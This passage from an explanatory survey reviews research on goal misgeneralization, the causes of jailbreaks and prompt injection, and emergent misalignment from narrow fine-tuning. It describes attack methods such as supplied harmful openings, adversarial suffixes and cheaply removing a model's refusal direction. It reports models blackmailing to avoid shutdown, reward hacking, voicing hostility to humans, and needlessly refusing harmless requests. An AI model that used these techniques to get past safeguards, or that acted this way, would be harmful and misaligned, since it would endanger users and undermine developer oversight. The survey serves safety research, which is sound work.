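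Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, propose a method that searches for the informative levels automatically. It relies on regret, which is how far a policy falls short of the best possible result on a level:

regret(π, θ) = max V(π′, θ) − V(π, θ)

V(π, θ) is the average total reward that policy π earns on level θ, and the maximum is over all policies π′. Ordinary training maximizes the average reward over a fixed mix of levels, while minimax regret training minimizes the largest regret on any level.

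Suppose there are only two levels, one with the cheese in the corner and one with it elsewhere, and the second makes up 1 percent of training. Reaching the cheese earns a reward of 1, however long it takes.

| Policy | Reward, cheese in corner | Reward, cheese elsewhere | Average in training | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the corner | 1 | 0 | 0.99 | 1 |
| Go to the cheese | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

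Training never finds the exact optimum. If it stops within 0.02 of the best average reward, it may produce a policy that goes to the corner. Getting within 0.02 of the smallest possible worst-case regret rules that policy out, because its worst-case regret is 1. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove general versions of both results. Training on average reward can produce the wrong goal whenever the levels that distinguish the goals are no more common than the training's margin of error. A policy within some margin of minimax regret is within the same margin of the best average reward on any mix of the available levels.

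The method's use of regret rather than low reward matters. In a third level where a wall surrounds the cheese, every policy would earn 0. The corner policy and the cheese policy would then have the same worst-case reward, so training to maximize worst-case reward would not distinguish them. Both have a regret of 0 on this level, because no policy could do better, so the level where they differ still determines which has the higher maximum regret.

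In practice, an adversary estimates the agent's regret on many levels and keeps training the agent on those with the highest estimates. As long as the agent goes to the corner, the adversary selects more levels with the cheese elsewhere, and these can become far more common than the original 1 percent. Nobody has to know in advance which wrong goal the agent has learned, so the method doesn't require a theory of which features are salient to the network, even though such a theory is the best way to predict the wrong goal.

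Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested this in three maze games. When the cheese was usually in the corner, ordinary training produced the wrong goal until about 10 percent of levels had the cheese elsewhere. The threshold was also about 10 percent in a game with keys and chests, but only 1 percent in a game with cheese on a dish. The 2 percent that helped so much in CoinRun is therefore not a general rule. In the corner game, all the regret-based methods still worked at 1 percent, and some worked at lower percentages. The strongest method, which also edited levels to produce similar ones and calculated the best possible reward exactly, worked in all three games at every nonzero percentage tested, down to one level in 100,000.

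Regret can be calculated exactly in a small maze but rarely elsewhere. The more practical versions assume that the agent's best result so far on a level is the best possible. With keys and chests, the agent seldom achieved a high reward by chance on the levels that mattered, so the adversary underestimated the agent's regret there, and the level-editing method did worse than ordinary training. If no training level separates the two goals, the adversary has none to favor, and the method works only if its edits can create one.

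Abdel Sadek and colleagues also assume that the reward is correct on the unusual levels, but acknowledge that designers may have specified it badly there. If the reward is wrong on some rare level, an agent that behaves as intended there has high regret, and the adversary will keep returning it to that level until it learns to do something unintended.

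## Why jailbreaks work

A jailbreak is an input that makes a model comply with a request its developers trained it to refuse. Unlike the failures described so far, it involves an adversary, who looks for an input that works and looks again after each fix. An explanation is therefore most useful if it also covers attacks nobody has invented yet.

### Competing objectives and uneven coverage

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) traces jailbreaks to two problems with training. The first, competing objectives, arises because developers train a model to predict text and follow instructions as well as to refuse harmful requests, and a prompt can make refusal conflict with the other two aims. The second, mismatched generalization, arises because pretraining covers many more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model may understand a harmful request in a form it never learned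 to refuse.

The researchers used these ideas to design attacks that restrict how the model may word its answer, attacks that put the request in an unusual form, and combinations of the two. They tested the attacks on 32 harmful requests from the developers' own safety tests. GPT-4 answered 3 percent of the plain requests and Claude v1.3 answered none. Under the most effective combinations, GPT-4 answered 94 percent and Claude answered 84 percent. Results were similar for 317 other requests that the researchers had not seen while designing the attacks.

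Control experiments supported both parts of the theory. One attack based on competing objectives worked on 22 percent of requests to GPT-4, but on only 6 percent after the researchers changed the words that created the conflict. Another attack's success rate fell from 25 percent to zero when they reversed its instructions. To test mismatched generalization, they encoded requests in a way that GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly couldn't read. GPT-4 complied with 34 percent of the encoded requests, and was vulnerable to this attack because it was capable enough to read them.

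Wei and colleagues concluded that making models larger would not solve either problem. They also doubted that training against one attack at a time would be enough. Claude v1.3 refused every role-play attack, probably because Anthropic had trained it to, and it even refused a harmless request phrased as role-play. Yet for each of the 32 harmful requests, at least one of the other attacks worked.

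The theory has lasted, partly because it is so broad. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still calls it a prominent hypothesis but says the reasons for specific failures are not understood well enough. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) reports support for mismatched generalization from attacks that combine techniques a model can resist individually. But almost any successful jailbreak will look, in hindsight, like something safety training didn't cover. A stricter test would first identify the gaps in a model's safety data and then check whether attacks succeed there. Wei's team couldn't do this because OpenAI and Anthropic had not published their data.

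### Same data, different jailbreaks

If training data determined which jailbreaks work, two models trained on the same data should fail on the same prompts. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, using 25 pretraining datasets. For each dataset, they took three models whose pretraining differed only in random seed, and safety-trained two copies of each on the same examples in different orders. The resulting 150 models each had a billion parameters. The team then measured how often each model complied with each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts, and how closely these rates matched between models.

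| What two models share | Correlation between their compliance rates |
|---|---|
| The same pretraining run | 0.984 |
| The same data, but separate pretraining runs | 0.811 |
| Neither the data nor the run | 0.779 |

Sharing data thus made little difference unless the models also came from the same run. Even when a run was repeated with its original seed, the correlation was only 0.844, because tiny irregularities in the hardware's calculations can change the course of training. For models trained on the same data in different runs, the most effective of 91 attack templates was the same in only 27 percent of cases.

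Data mattered more for how often a model complied overall, accounting for about half the variation between models, although this estimate is very uncertain. The correlation of 0.779 between unrelated models is also high. All the models tended to refuse the plainest requests and comply with the strongest attacks, and a general theory such as Wei's can explain this pattern. Predicting which prompts will work on a particular model seems to require testing that model, much as the random seed could change which goal a maze agent pursued. Nobody has repeated the experiment with large models, which would be very expensive.

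### Safety training that changes the first few words

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, identified a more specific weakness, which is that safety training mainly affects the first few tokens of an answer. The probability of a harmful answer is the probability of its opening multiplied by the probability of the rest given that opening. Suppose a model begins a harmful answer 1 percent of the time and finishes 95 percent of those it begins. It gives a full harmful answer to fewer than 1 in 100 requests, so it looks safe in ordinary tests. But an attacker who can make it begin a harmful answer will get the full answer 95 percent of the time.

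Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1 percent of its responses to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". Its base model gave harmful answers 68.6 percent of the time, but starting its answers with one of five refusal phrases cut that rate to between 2.1 and 16.4 percent. Pretraining had already taught the model how to continue a refusal, so safety training needed to add little more than the opening words. On harmful answers, the chat model's predictions also differed from the base model's mainly in the first few tokens.

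Qi and colleagues attribute this to the training data and the way training assigns rewards. People who write example responses don't naturally start helping with a crime and then refuse halfway through. In reinforcement learning, once the model reliably begins its answers with a refusal, it almost never produces a harmful opening that it could learn to recover from.

To fix this, they supplied the missing examples. They fine-tuned the chat model on 256 harmful requests, often paired with the start of a harmful answer that broke off into a refusal. They also included ordinary requests to keep the model useful. The table shows how often attacks succeeded. Where there are two figures, they come from two sets of requests.

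| Attack | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Supplying the first 5 tokens of a harmful answer | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Supplying the first 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Adding a suffix found by automated search | 36.5%, 65.6% | 18.4%, 19.0% |
| Changing the settings for random sampling | 54.9%, 84.3% | 11.3%, 1.0% |

The results in the first two rows are unsurprising, because the new training examples were much like these attacks. The other two are better evidence for the explanation, because the examples contained no such suffixes or settings. The model also remained almost as useful on ordinary tasks. But the team knew about all these attacks when it designed the repair, and the suffixes still worked almost a fifth of the time.

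The explanation also led to a successful prediction about fine-tuning. Training the chat model on 100 harmful examples removed most of its safety within six updates, and its predictions for the first few tokens of a response changed the most. Qi and colleagues reasoned that limiting those changes would preserve its safety. They added a strong penalty for changing the model's predictions for the first five tokens and a weak one for the rest. After full fine-tuning on the harmful examples, attacks succeeded 4.6 percent of the time, compared with 88.9 percent without the penalty. The penalty helps a company that lets customers fine-tune its models on its own servers, but not one that has published the weights.

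Later work has extended safety training further into the answer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes a staged form of preference training that suppressed harmful content between tokens 20 and 100 about 2.7 times as strongly as standard DPO. Models trained this way also resisted supplied openings better. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) shows that information about harm is available late in an answer even without such training. Inserting the tokens that normally mark the start of the assistant's turn produced activations that distinguished harmful answers more clearly the longer the answer ran, even though the model had kept writing.

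### A direction for refusal

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi, Obeso and colleagues looked for the computation behind refusal in 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they computed a steering direction from harmful and harmless instructions. Removing this direction from the activations stopped the models from refusing most harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. For example, Gemma 7B refused to list the benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga can be dangerous.

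The team then examined how an adversarial suffix, a string of apparent nonsense found by automated search, disables refusal in a small Qwen model. The suffix almost eliminated the refusal signal, while a random suffix of the same length left it strong. The eight attention heads that normally contribute most to the signal had shifted their attention from the harmful request to the suffix. This account is detailed, but it covers only one suffix in one model.

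An attack based on this explanation came before any repair. Anyone who has a model's weights can edit them to remove the direction permanently. Arditi and colleagues estimate that this costs less than $5 in computing for a model with 70 billion parameters. The edited models performed about as well as the originals on most tests.

The single-direction account of refusal now looks too simple. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) found cones of up to five dimensions in which every direction they sampled controlled refusal. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal, such as declining to help with crimes or to answer requests that lack necessary details. Most pairs of directions had a cosine similarity of only 0.4 to 0.6. Yet steering along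 any of them had nearly the same effect, increasing refusals of both harmful and harmless requests. The choice of direction mainly affected the style of the refusal.

Removing directions revealed differences that adding them had not. When Joad and colleagues removed the safety direction, safety refusals largely disappeared, but the models still declined about 30 to 50 percent of requests that were incomplete or beyond their abilities. Their analysis of features suggests that the different kinds of refusal share a core set of features and that particular kinds have additional ones. Arditi's direction therefore controls refusal effectively but does not fully describe how a model produces it.

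### Recognizing harm without refusing

To refuse a harmful request, a model must detect that it is harmful and then decline it. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025), Jiachen Zhao and colleagues found a direction for harmfulness at the last token of the user's request and a separate one for refusal a few tokens later, just before the answer begins.

Steering along either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction makes a model refuse harmless requests, so the researchers needed another test to distinguish them. They added a question asking whether the request could cause harm, which the model normally answers "No" for a harmless request. Steering along the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction generally left it at "No". A reader of the team's summary objected that "No" isn't a refusal here, so the refusal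 direction might only promote words that often appear in refusals. One of the researchers agreed that its effect may be that shallow. Either way, the experiment shows that the two directions have different effects. Some jailbreaks weakened the refusal signal while leaving the harmfulness signal strong.

*HARC* (Chua, Wu et al., 2026) compared three types of successful attack on Llama-3.1-8B. Attacks that assigned the model a persona suppressed its refusal signal but not its harmfulness signal. Attacks that reworded the request did the opposite. When attackers disguised the request as a programming task, both signals were weak. The simplest account of refusal, that the model refuses when its refusal signal is active, does not easily explain the rewording attacks, because the model complied while that signal was active. Once the model began to answer, both signals were strong for the persona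 and rewording attacks but weaker for the programming attacks.

This suggested training a model so that harmfulness and refusal signals occur together. Chua and colleagues measured each signal as the cosine similarity between the activations and the relevant direction, written p_harm and p_ref. For harmful prompts, they added this penalty to the training objective:

max(0, m − p_harm) + max(0, m − p_ref)

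The penalty is zero only when both signals reach the target level m. For harmless prompts, a similar penalty discourages both signals. The researchers applied these penalties to the prompt and to the first 32 tokens of the answer, so that the model could still refuse if it detected the harm only after it began answering. They also trained the model to refuse harmful requests in writing and to keep its answers to harmless ones unchanged.

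The table compares the results with those of other training methods. The first column averages results across four kinds of attack, including disguised code, and the last shows refusals of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones.

| Llama-3.1-8B | Attacks that worked | Disguised code that worked | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original chat model | 43.0% | 35.0% | 10.9% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on refusals | 15.7% | 45.5% | 23.9% |
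| DPO on safety preferences | 6.7% | 15.7% | 48.8% |
| HARC | 9.2% | 29.0% | 3.5% |
| HARC with DPO | 1.5% | 6.0% | 10.0% |

HARC, a repair based on internal mechanism, reduced successful attacks without the usual increase in false refusals. The requirement to leave harmless answers unchanged may partly explain this result, since the fine-tuned model in the second row had no such requirement. The penalty also adds its two terms together, so the formula does not make refusal depend on recognizing harm. However, the directions did become more similar during training, as the team intended.

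The analysis helps explain why disguised code remained difficult to defend against: the training had hardly any harmfulness signal to strengthen. The attack is also a clear case of mismatched generalization. Ordinary training on refusals made it more successful, and it worked against the unmodified 70-billion-parameter Llama 68.8 percent of the time, about twice as often as against the smaller one. Wei and colleagues had warned that greater capability could make such attacks more successful. Chua and colleagues did not test HARC against attackers who know how it works, and fine-tuning on about 160 harmful examples is enough to undo it.

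### Instructions and data in one stream

Some attacks depend on the model's architecture. Most software keeps the instructions it executes apart from the data it processes, but a language model receives both as one sequence of tokens. If an email contains the sentence "Forward this to everyone", an assistant asked to summarize the email may forward it instead. This is prompt injection, a relative of jailbreaking in which the harmful instruction arrives inside the data.

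*ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) marks the difference between instructions and data in the model's input vectors. A standard model starts with the same vector for a word in either role. ASIDE leaves instruction vectors unchanged and rotates data vectors by 90 degrees, replacing each pair of numbers (a, b) with (−b, a). The rotation adds no trainable weights, and every later layer can in principle detect it.

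The researchers fine-tuned several base models with and without the rotation, using ordinary instruction data and no safety examples. The standard models got special tokens and a written explanation to mark which text was data. Even so, the rotation raised a score for separating instructions from data by 12.3 to 44.1 percentage points, with little change in usefulness. On four tests of injected instructions, the average attack success rate fell from 14.7 to 4.9 percent, from 15.3 to 8.8 percent, from 45.6 to 28.1 percent and from 45 to 36 percent.

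Because only the architecture differed, these experiments are good evidence that the shared representation contributes to prompt injection. It can't be the only cause, since many injections still worked. The method requires software that correctly labels each token as instruction or data. An email program can do this, but a harmful request typed into a chatbot is an instruction, so labeling it correctly gives the model no reason to refuse.

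### Crowded activations

Another explanation is superposition. A network often represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features' directions must overlap. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) describes how an attacker can exploit this overlap. Suppose a feature has a cosine similarity of 0.1 with each of 100 others. Increasing each of the others by only 0.05 raises the first feature's reading by 100 × 0.1 × 0.05, or 0.5.

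The paper's experiments with toy models varied how many features shared each dimension. Vulnerability generally increased with that number, apart from a dip when features were arranged in opposite pairs. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) extends the idea to image recognition, where the arrangement of features helped predict which attacks would transfer between models and which image classes were most vulnerable. Its experiments show that superposition is sufficient for such weaknesses but not that it is necessary.

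Neither set of experiments involved a language model's refusals. Superposition could plausibly help explain why nonsense suffixes work, since automated search can combine many small effects. It is a less natural explanation for persona attacks, which people write by hand and which work through their meaning.

### Filters around the model

Developers can also block harmful exchanges without knowing why the model would comply. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes separate models that check users' requests and the chatbot's answers. In automated tests, these classifiers stopped various attacks, including strategies absent from their training data. They increased the refusal rate in ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the computation required by 23.7 percent.

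*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways people got around earlier constitutional classifiers. Some attackers scattered a harmful request through innocent material and had the model reassemble it. Others had the model disguise its answer, sometimes so well that only someone who had seen the prompt could understand it. Such disguises can make the model much less competent. On a difficult science test, two of these attacks reduced Claude Opus 4's score from 74.2 percent to 32.3 percent in one case and 49 percent in the other.

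Anthropic responded by giving one classifier both sides of the conversation. To reduce computation, it added a probe, a simple classifier that reads the chatbot's activations as it writes. The probe checks all traffic and passes about 5.5 percent to a larger classifier, and the system combines their scores. On about 7,000 saved exchanges from people whose attacks had not been used in training, a probe alone missed roughly 1.4 percent of attacks, although Cunningham and colleagues caution that their method may undercount failures.

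In a trial on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025, the complete system flagged 0.05 percent of queries. Some of these may have been harmful, so the rate of false refusals was at most 0.05 percent. The system needed 3.5 percent as much extra computing as the previous generation of classifiers.

Anthropic also paid people to spend an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the system. They tried to find one method that would get it to answer eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In about 198,000 attempts, they found one serious weakness, defined as an attack that got the system to answer more than five of the questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. No attack got it to answer all eight in that much detail. At the previous generation's failure rate, they would have found about 3.7 serious weaknesses, so the improvement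 is encouraging but could partly be luck. Experts outside the paid program, using automated tools and considerable effort, did find attacks that worked on all the questions against an intermediate version.

### Attacks unknown in advance

Wei and colleagues came closest to predicting new kinds of attack. Besides deriving attacks from their theory, they warned in 2023 that a filter less sophisticated than the model it guards would miss requests and answers in forms it couldn't interpret. The disguised answers that defeated Anthropic's first classifiers fit this warning, though those classifiers lacked the context of the conversation and might have understood the answers with it. Arditi and colleagues made a narrower prediction, that removing one direction would disable refusal, and it did in all 13 models. Qi and colleagues mostly gave a single explanation for known attacks, but they also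 correctly predicted where a defense against harmful fine-tuning should act.

Of these repairs, Anthropic's latest classifiers have the best evidence of resisting unfamiliar attacks, because people spent months of working time inventing attacks specifically for them. Qi's and Chua's repairs were tested against established attacks, so the attacks' lower success rates are weaker evidence of what a determined attacker could do. But the classifiers guard against only a few kinds of weapons, whereas safety training is supposed to cover every harmful request.

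The classifiers don't depend on a theory of jailbreaks, but they now use the model's internal mechanism. The larger classifier derives from Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model than the Claude Sonnet 4.5 it guards. This seems to contradict Wei's view that a safeguard must be as sophisticated as the model, but the system also includes a probe that reads Sonnet's own activations, so it can use whatever Sonnet has already computed about a disguised request. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe and the separate classifiers made different mistakes, which is why combining them caught more attacks than either did alone.

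## Narrow training that makes a model broadly misaligned

Unlike a jailbreak, which needs an attacker, a developer's fine-tuning can make a model malicious without anyone intending it. In early 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues at the nonprofit Truthful AI fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code, and it began giving malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. They called this emergent misalignment.

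Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025) describes the experiment, in which researchers fine-tuned models on 6,000 examples, each with a request such as "Write a function that copies a file" and a reply containing a security flaw. Nothing in the data labeled the code as insecure. After this training, a model asked for three philosophical thoughts replied that AI should enslave humans. Fine-tuned GPT-4o gave clearly misaligned answers 20 percent of the time on a few selected questions and 5.9 percent of the time on a larger set. Without the fine-tuning, it almost never did.

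The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler* reports two control experiments that narrowed down the cause. Models trained on secure answers to the same requests did not become misaligned. Neither did models trained on the same insecure answers when users had asked for insecure code for educational purposes. Flawed code alone was therefore not enough to cause misalignment, and the intentions that the replies implied seemed to matter. The misaligned models refused harmful requests much more often than jailbroken models did but gave more malicious answers to innocent questions, so they had not simply lost their safety training.

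Before publishing, the team asked AI safety researchers to rate how surprising various possible results would be. The researchers rated the actual results as highly surprising, especially the praise of Hitler and the hostility to humans. Knowing that training changes behavior had not led the field to expect these results.

### Persona features

OpenAI looked for the proximate mechanism. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, first showed that the effect was not peculiar to code. Bad advice on health, law, car maintenance and other subjects also made GPT-4o broadly misaligned. They then compared the model before and after fine-tuning, using a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features. They had trained the autoencoder on pretraining text, because they expected the relevant features to form during pretraining. The search had four steps:

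1. Run both versions of the model on 44 questions that might elicit misaligned answers, and rank the features by how much their activation rose after fine-tuning.
2. Take the 1,000 features near the top of the ranking and steer the original model with each.
3. Keep the ten that most strongly caused misalignment while leaving at least 90 percent of answers coherent, and check that subtracting them makes misaligned models behave better.
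4. Read the texts that activate these ten features most.

The strongest feature, which Wang and colleagues named the "toxic persona" feature, responded to quotations from morally questionable characters and to role-play jailbreaks. Several other features responded to sarcasm, including long passages of satirical bad advice. Adding the toxic persona feature made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. This is good evidence that the feature is part of the mechanism. A follow-up, OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, found that other features became less active during the same fine-tuning, and that reactivating some of them also realigned the models.

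The features represent several misaligned personas, which vary with the training data. Training on obviously wrong advice mostly activated features for sarcasm and produced more absurd answers, while training on subtly wrong advice activated a feature for understatement. Models trained on insecure code differed most from the rest and more often expressed a desire for control.

A little retraining reversed the effect. After 35 training steps on secure code, with four examples per step, the misaligned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 0.1 percent of the time. The same number of steps on correct health advice reduced the rate to 0.5 percent. But *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that a similarly quick recovery in its own experiments came largely from a difference in response length between the two datasets. The same artifact may not explain OpenAI's result, but anyone repeating the experiment should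 control for length.

The toxic persona feature also became more active before behavior changed. When Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad training examples, its activation increased substantially with as little as 5 percent bad data. Misaligned answers appeared only at 25 percent for health advice and 75 percent for code. Monitoring the feature would have given a developer an early warning, but only if the developer knew which of 2.1 million features to monitor. OpenAI had chosen this one by studying models it already knew to be misaligned. When the team ranked features using only the fine-tuning data, the toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features were still among the top 100, so someone checking that list carefully might have found them.

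### Why learn a character instead of a habit?

A model could in principle learn to write insecure code and otherwise stay the same. Wang and colleagues suggest that strengthening a bad persona lowers the training penalty by making insecure code more probable, and that it also strengthens the persona's other behavior, much as unrewarded traits spread with rewarded ones. This explains how training could make the model broadly misaligned, but not why it does so instead of teaching the model only to write insecure code.

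Narrow training seems to make a model broadly misaligned partly because a general solution fits the narrow data better. *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment* summarizes experiments in which a generally misaligned solution consistently reached a lower training loss on narrow data than a narrow solution did. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried several training schedules on one narrow dataset. No strong run kept the model better aligned in general while fitting the data equally well.

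Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, compares two deeper explanations. On the inference account, the training data are evidence about what kind of author writes the assistant's replies. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model initially gives odds of 1 to 10,000 that the author is malicious. A malicious author would put an unexplained flaw in half of all replies and a well-meaning one in 1 percent, so each flawed reply multiplies the odds by 50. After three flawed replies, the odds are 12.5 to 1 that the author is malicious. If the user asked for flawed code to show a class, both kinds of author would supply it, so the odds would not change, which matches the educational control. The calculation is only an analogy, since real training is far slower, and Betley's team found little misalignment with 500 different examples.

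On the accumulation account, broad misalignment is a by-product of optimization, because some of the changes that help with the narrow task also affect unrelated behavior.

Nadaf tested both on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any harmful fine-tuning. The model read the same replies after a prompt that described the speaker as reckless and after one that described the speaker as cautious, so any difference in activations came only from the description. The differences in four unrelated domains, including code, lay in largely the same few dimensions. Removing these dimensions from the activations throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7 percent to zero, while removing random dimensions changed nothing. Adding them to the original model produced misalignment in up to 45.4 percent of answers. Spreading a fixed amount of bad data over four domains also made broad misalignment worse,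 as one would expect if the data are evidence about character.

These results favor the inference account, with some reservations. The removal also stopped the model from learning the narrow behavior, so it can't be used to teach that behavior without the character. And the model used to test the inference account didn't show the contrast between insecure and educational code that inspired it. In Nadaf's fine-tuning runs, insecure code produced 1.8 to 5.2 percent misaligned answers, while the educational version produced 4.5 to 8.0 percent.

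### Distance from the training data

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, reject the idea that the model acquires a general evil persona. They took 822 real user prompts that a model could answer harmfully and used the original model's activations to measure each prompt's distance from the average fine-tuning prompt. Theფine-tuned model's answers tended to be more harmful when this distance was smaller. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73, compared with close to zero for the models before fine-tuning.

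That figure is somewhat inflated because Li and colleagues averaged prompts in groups of up to 20 and reported the layer with the strongest correlation, though many other layers showed the same pattern. Further support comes from the finding that the same bad content caused about half as much misalignment in code as in a conversational format, which more closely resembles the test questions.

They also tested whether different datasets produce the same internal direction for misalignment. In an Olmo model trained on bad medical advice, removing the model's own misalignment direction cut misaligned answers from 4.5 to 1.3 percent. Removing the direction found in a copy trained on insecure code instead raised them to 15.3 percent. A repair based on one misaligned model can therefore make another more misaligned.

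When Li and colleagues instead used a system prompt to tell models to be evil, harmfulness showed no consistent relationship with distance. This counts against the view that fine-tuning makes a model adopt an evil persona on every prompt. But distance alone doesn't explain why answers to philosophical questions become malicious rather than careless. The two accounts are compatible if a model is more likely to adopt a bad persona when a prompt resembles the data that strengthened that persona.

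### Pretraining text about villains and AI

If fine-tuning strengthens an existing character, pretraining must have supplied it. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found features in four open models that could cause misalignment in up to 62 percent of answers. They then searched a million web documents from a pretraining corpus for likely sources of these features and repeatedly found stories about villains, domination and agents that do harm. This shows that the features resemble such stories, but only pretraining a model without the stories could show that they cause the features.

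Controlled pretraining experiments do exist for a related failure, in which an AI assistant puts self-preservation, deception or power ahead of what its developers want. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, varying only the text about AI. They trained one on ordinary web text and another on the same text with most discussion of AI filtered out. They trained the other two on ordinary text plus synthetic documents, about 1 percent of the total, in which AI systems behaved badly for one model and well for the other. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned of two actions.

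| Pretraining text | Scenarios like those in the synthetic documents | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Misbehaving AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Only the text differed, so this is strong evidence that writing about AI influences how a model predicts an AI will act. Adding good examples helped much more than removing bad ones. The effect partly survived later training. With a system prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behavior, the model trained on text about well-behaved AI chose the misaligned action 9 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the ordinary model. Surprisingly, the model trained on extra text about misbehaving AI also ended up better aligned than the ordinary one after the same later training. Tice and colleagues suggest that more exposure to the bad behavior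 may have made it easier for later training to target.

Anthropic reached a similar conclusion about Claude 4 models, which sometimes blackmailed an engineer in fictional tests to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) argues that safety training had consisted mostly of chats, so in unfamiliar situations the model fell back on what it had learned about AI characters in pretraining. In a related sabotage test, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Further training on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's description of the character it wants) and on stories about admirable AIs reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent. Because the stories weren't about blackmail, this tests the explanation better than training on the same scenario would have.

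MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) found that models that learned to reward hack also became misaligned in other ways, which is the most direct link to emergent misalignment. According to *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026), the wider misalignment disappeared when the researchers first trained the model on documents that broke the association between reward hacking and bad behavior.

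But later data can easily outweigh such documents. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 190 million tokens about dispatchers who send out trading ships according to a fair charter. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 decisions in which following the charter and maximizing profit led to the same choice. When the charter and profit later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90 percent of the time. Replacing 2 percent of the fine-tuning decisions with ones that favored profit cut this to 13 percent, though the model still endorsed the charter about as often as before when asked.

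### Inoculation prompting

The educational control suggests a repair. If bad examples do less damage when the user asked for them, developers can add the request themselves. Two papers in 2025 developed this idea under the same name, inoculation prompting. It works as follows:

1. Developers start with training data that show something useful along with a bad trait they can't easily remove.
2. They add an instruction that asks for the bad trait, such as "You are a malicious, evil assistant."
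3. They fine-tune the model on the data with the instruction in place.
4. They leave the instruction out when they deploy the model.

*Inoculation Prompting* (2025), by Daniel Tan and colleagues, explains the effect in terms of training pressure. Suppose a model would give a particular malicious reply 1 percent of the time, or 50 percent if instructed to be evil. The training penalty for that reply is −ln 0.01, about 4.6, without the instruction but only 0.7 with it. Because the instruction already makes the reply much more likely, training puts less pressure on the model to change in general. What the model does learn may depend on the instruction.

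The other *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), by Wichers and colleagues, sketches a mathematical model in which only a fraction k of what a model learns under the instruction carries over to prompts without it. As a simplified example, suppose k is 0.5 and training raises a bad trait to a level of 100. Without the instruction, the trait starts at 0 and rises by the full 100 points. If the instruction alone raises it to 80, training adds 20 points, of which only 10 carry over. But a useful skill that gains 60 points under the instruction also keeps only 30 of them on prompts without it.

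Two predictions follow from this model, and both have some support. First, instructions that elicit the bad trait more strongly should work better, and Wichers and colleagues found that they do. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that many instructions barely elicit misalignment, perhaps because safety-trained models reject them. Second, inoculation should sometimes suppress traits that developers want. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) cites such a case and proposes adding the instruction only to the mixed examples and using a small clean set without it to teach the wanted behavior.

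The meaning of the instruction may not explain the whole effect. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), models first trained on documents in which AI behaves unsafely only after a special token. That token then served as the inoculation, and this made the models better aligned when the token was absent. Documents about harmless behavior after the token, such as relating every question to the Golden Gate Bridge, also helped, but less.

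### Misalignment that waits for a cue

In *Conditional misalignment* (April 2026), Dubiński, Betley and colleagues tested whether common repairs remove emergent misalignment or only confine it to certain contexts. They had reason to suspect the latter because, in the original experiment, GPT-4o's rate of misaligned answers had risen from 20 to 65 percent when the prompt evoked coding. They repaired models in three ways, then asked the usual questions with and without a cue from the training data.

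The first repair was to dilute the insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations, and the second was to train on such conversations afterwards. In both cases the cue was a system prompt asking for the answer as a Python string. The third repair was inoculation. In one test, the researchers used data in which the assistant gives harmless answers that match Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as its favorite composer. Every such question came with the same formatting instruction, which the tests also included. The inoculation prompt was "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character", and repeating it was the cue. The table shows the results. The rate for insecure code before repair comes from the original experiment.

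| Repair | Before repair | After repair, no cue | After repair, with cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code diluted to 20% of the data (GPT-4o) | 20% | Under 0.4% | 22.3% |
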